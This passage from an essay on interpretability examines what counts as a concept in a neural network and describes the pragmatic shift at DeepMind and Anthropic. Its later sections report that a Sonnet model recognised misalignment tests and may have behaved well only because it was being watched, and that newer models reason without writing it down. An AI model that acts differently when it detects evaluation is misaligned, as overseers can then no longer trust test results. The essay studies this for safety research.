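Even a small network trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 is 2, has proved difficult. Researchers first checked every possible input to one of its blocks and concluded that it multiplied sines and cosines. A later hypothesis was that it did so by using the identity

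*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4

and approximating each square with straight lines. Further analysis found that the block was approximating a trigonometric integral. The network had not changed, but the proposed steps of its computation had.

### Abstract entities and classes of instances

Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing a concept is. Barez and colleagues treat it as an abstract entity, a unit of information that can recur in different contexts. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines it as a relation between a set of examples and a symbol. The concept "red" relates the word "red" to red things, and the Latin word "rubrum" is a sound translation because it applies to the same things.

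A latent could serve as the symbol for the set of examples that activate it. Interpreting the latent would then mean finding a word that applies to the same examples. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether a concept exists, because any set of examples can be given a symbol. People supply the inputs and the word, and the network determines which inputs activate the latent.

If a concept is an abstract entity, a network could have it even if the dataset contains no examples of it, and a label could match every example and still be wrong. This view better fits some of the concepts that the philosopher David Chalmers lists in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which include "cat", "plus", "election" and "Golden Gate Bridge". It is easy to collect pictures of cats, but harder to collect every input on which a model uses addition. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance,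 uses addition even for questions about months, although those questions contain no plus sign.

### Concepts without human words

If networks have concepts of their own, some of them may have no name in any human language. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people cannot understand AI with their existing vocabulary, because humans and machines have different concepts. They proposed inventing words for the concepts that humans and machines need to communicate to each other.

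Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish between concepts that people don't yet understand and "alien concepts", which they could never understand. There is some evidence that people can learn unfamiliar concepts from machines. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who became better at solving positions based on these concepts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything important to an AI system's behaviour, given good enough explanations. They offer no argument for the conjecture, but point out that interpretability could achieve little if most of a model's important concepts were alien.

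A weaker possibility, that many concepts are understandable but unnamed, is already a problem for evaluations that use human labels. Suppose that a latent is active on exactly the 100 texts to which some unnamed machine concept applies. The closest human concept applies to 80 texts, 60 of which are among those 100. The latent's F1 score is then

2 × 60 / (100 + 80) = 0.67

The score alone doesn't show whether a latent detects the human concept badly or detects something else perfectly.

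Human labels are still useful for testing whether a method can find a concept people have chosen, such as "French", but they are less suitable for measuring how many of the network's own concepts the method has found.

Researchers could use the possibility of unnamed concepts to excuse any latent that makes no sense. To claim that such a latent represents a machine concept, a researcher should have evidence that doesn't depend on a name. For example, the latent might recur in other training runs and have a consistent effect on the output, including for new inputs. People might also learn from examples to predict when the latent will be active, even if they can't describe what the examples have in common.

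### Working without a settled definition

Pragmatists think useful research can proceed without answering these questions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. They were disappointed with the progress of that work and now preferred to work on specific safety problems and measure whether their methods helped.

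Nanda gives an example in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Researchers wanted to test one of Anthropic's Sonnet models for misalignment, but the model could recognise that it was being tested. They seem to have suppressed this recognition with a vector computed from a difference in activations, which allowed them to continue testing. According to Nanda, pursuing near-complete understanding contributed essentially nothing to this success.

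Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team had historically focused on decomposing networks into understandable components. Over the previous year, it had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside new research that describes models at different levels of abstraction. One reason was that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so reading their output may reveal less. The team also needed to investigate incidents in which models behaved badly.

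The change of priorities is a judgement about where research effort will help most. It doesn't show that full decomposition is impossible or remove the need for definitions. Lindsey notes that investigations of incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Any account of that is a claim about what the model represented, and it can be wrong.

The same problem arises in Nanda's example. If the model misbehaves more often when researchers add the vector, it might previously have behaved well because it recognised the test. The vector might also have made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests, which could have the same effect. To tell these explanations apart, the researchers need to decide what would count as representing "this is a test". They could use Harding's conditions, for instance, and check separately whether the vector changes refusals in conversations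 that don't look like tests.

A working definition is enough for this, and it need not cover every concept in the network. But researchers should choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, when a vector changes the model's behaviour, they could say it represents whichever concept best fits the change.
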